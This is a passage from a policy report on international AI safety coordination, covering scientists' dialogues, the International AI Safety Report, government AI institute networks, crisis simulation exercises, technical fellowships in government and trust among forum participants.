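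At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the scientists warned that people with few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger tests and delay a model's release, and to put these in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also called on leading countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks.

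Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains both the English statement and its official Chinese translation, which do not quite match. The English text puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese puts hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. In English, "non-state actors" includes any non-governmental entity that intends to misuse AI and is able to, while in Chinese it means those acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks foreign networks for an intelligence agency could fall under the first definition but not the second, and the two governments might argue about exactly such companies. The scientists probably did not intend either difference, but two sides can sign the same statement and still agree to different things.

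Five months after the London meeting, the US and Chinese governments set up their channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel resembles what the scientists had recommended, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened between the meeting and the channel's creation, and neither government appears to have credited the dialogue.

The International AI Safety Report tries to give governments a common account of the evidence. Countries at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned it, and Bengio chairs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but that the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. Governments can therefore comment on a draft but cannot rewrite the findings.

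A government can still refuse to endorse the result. The United States supported the first report in 2025 but not the second, published in February 2026. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio saying that American officials had commented on earlier versions but "declined to sign the final version". He considered the refusal largely symbolic. It did not alter the evidence, but it gave foreign officials less reason to assume that the US government accepted the findings, and a shared text helps create common knowledge only if each side knows that the others accept it.

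The government AI institutes also formed a network. Its ten members, which include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya but not China, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They have tested the same models together in several languages, and learned how much small choices in a test can affect its result. This work could help with conditional promises, because two governments cannot agree on what score counts as dangerous until they agree on how to measure it. In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had already done, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name may make American participation easier, but it makes the network's purpose less clear to outsiders.

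### What happens when people play the crisis

Simulation exercises let people practise decisions that no government has yet had to make. The following games differ greatly in who takes part.

| Exercise | Sessions | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 2020–2024 | 43 | Rival states and AI developers |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | Senior US national security officials |
| RAND, Viral Uplift, 2026 | 10, with 119 participants | US response to AI-enabled biological threats |
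| RAND Europe, 2026 | 3, with 15 to 20 officials in each | Ministers of one government |

In Intelligence Rising, players act for governments such as the United States and China and for developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The facilitators found that players repeatedly reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust. Sudden crises upset players' plans, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Theft can undo an agreement even if every party intends to keep it, because a rival outside the agreement may steal the best model of a party that slows down. These lessons come from facilitators' experience of many different games, so they are better evidence of what blocks cooperation than of how often people cooperate.

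RAND has run far more exercises. By October 2025 it had completed 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, according to Girven, which implies about 13 or 14 players in each session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players discuss what a crisis means for the United States and how it should respond (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). One scenario was a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). Its players included senior officials, which makes the results more relevant to real decisions. But everyone in these games advises the same president, so the games cannot show whether an American promise would convince a Chinese player.

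The European exercises were also one-sided, but they tested communication between a government and a developer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, based on the International AI Safety Report, with senior German, Dutch and French officials. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released a similar model that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

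Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. They could not independently assess the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Players disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with possible adversaries, and found international negotiations too slow to help.

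The exercises' results appeared on July 1, 2026, and events soon confirmed two of them. The United States and China opened an incident channel without publicly defining a serious incident, and Byrne had to ask Anthropic for evidence he could not get any other way. Role-play is good at exposing such gaps because players try to use a procedure and discover that it does not exist.

Games are much weaker evidence of what real leaders would do. A player who breaks a promise risks only losing the game, while a real leader could lose an election or a company. The designers also decide how dangerous the AI is and whether players gain by cheating. They could still test whether a go-between helps by giving one to half the groups and comparing how many agreements survived. That would take many sessions. If agreements held in 60% of games with a go-between and 40% without, the gap could easily be due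 to chance with 20 games of each kind, but would be fairly convincing with 100 of each. RAND has shown that it can run exercises on that scale, though it would need to put rivals in the same room.

### Sending technical staff into government

Someone who knows both technology and government can explain each to the other day to day. In 2018, Duettmann and colleagues recommended closing the information gap between technologists in the San Francisco area and regulators in Washington. TechCongress, a non-profit, has done this since 2016 by placing technologists in congressional offices for about a year each. A fellow can tell a senator that a promised "evaluation" tested only a chatbot, or tell a former colleague why a committee cannot wait for perfect evidence.

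Whoever pays for a fellow's placement may influence it, or appear to. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies supporting AI fellows through a scientific association. An office that takes a fellow gets expertise it could not afford, but a company that competes with the funder may wonder whose concerns the fellow will take most seriously. Fellows may also hope for a job in the industry when their year ends.

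There is little evidence of how well placements work. The number of fellows, or of alumni who stay in government, shows that offices value them, but not that they improve decisions. A better study would compare offices that had a fellow with similar offices that applied for one but did not get one, and test how accurately staff in each could describe what a bill required of developers. No such study appears to have been published. The European exercises support having technical staff, since players without independent expertise had to rely on the developer. However, permanent employees could meet that need without the conflicts of interest.

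### Trust among those who attend

In 2018 Duettmann and colleagues wrote that their meetings helped organisations develop trust and common norms. Among the participants were Tom Brown of Google Brain, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI and Jade Leung of the Future of Humanity Institute, who both later took senior jobs at Britain's AI institute. People who already know each other can call to clear up a misunderstanding before it grows. But these careers also suggest that the meetings attracted people who already cared about AI safety and might have met anyway.

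Some forums do air disagreement. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes a session in New Delhi at which competition between companies and the idea of a slowdown caused tension. Often the more serious problem is that relevant developers are missing. When Meserole testified, the Frontier Model Forum's six members did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. A company worried that one of these developers would race ahead would learn little from the forum about that developer's intentions.

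Even regular contact has not always led members to accept checks from each other. Anthropic and OpenAI ran a joint exercise in 2025. Earlier in 2026, they came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude the agreement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*.

Defenders of the scientists' dialogues can point to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together Soviet and Western scientists from 1957 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes this comparison, though the magazine belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. The Pugwash scientists could not bind their governments either, but some had access to leaders, and their discussions helped prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Andrew Yao may have similar access, since Xi wrote to him in 2024 to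 praise his work. By this comparison, five meetings in three years are too few to judge the dialogues. But the test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and the scientists in London expected AI-enabled attacks to cause serious damage within a year.
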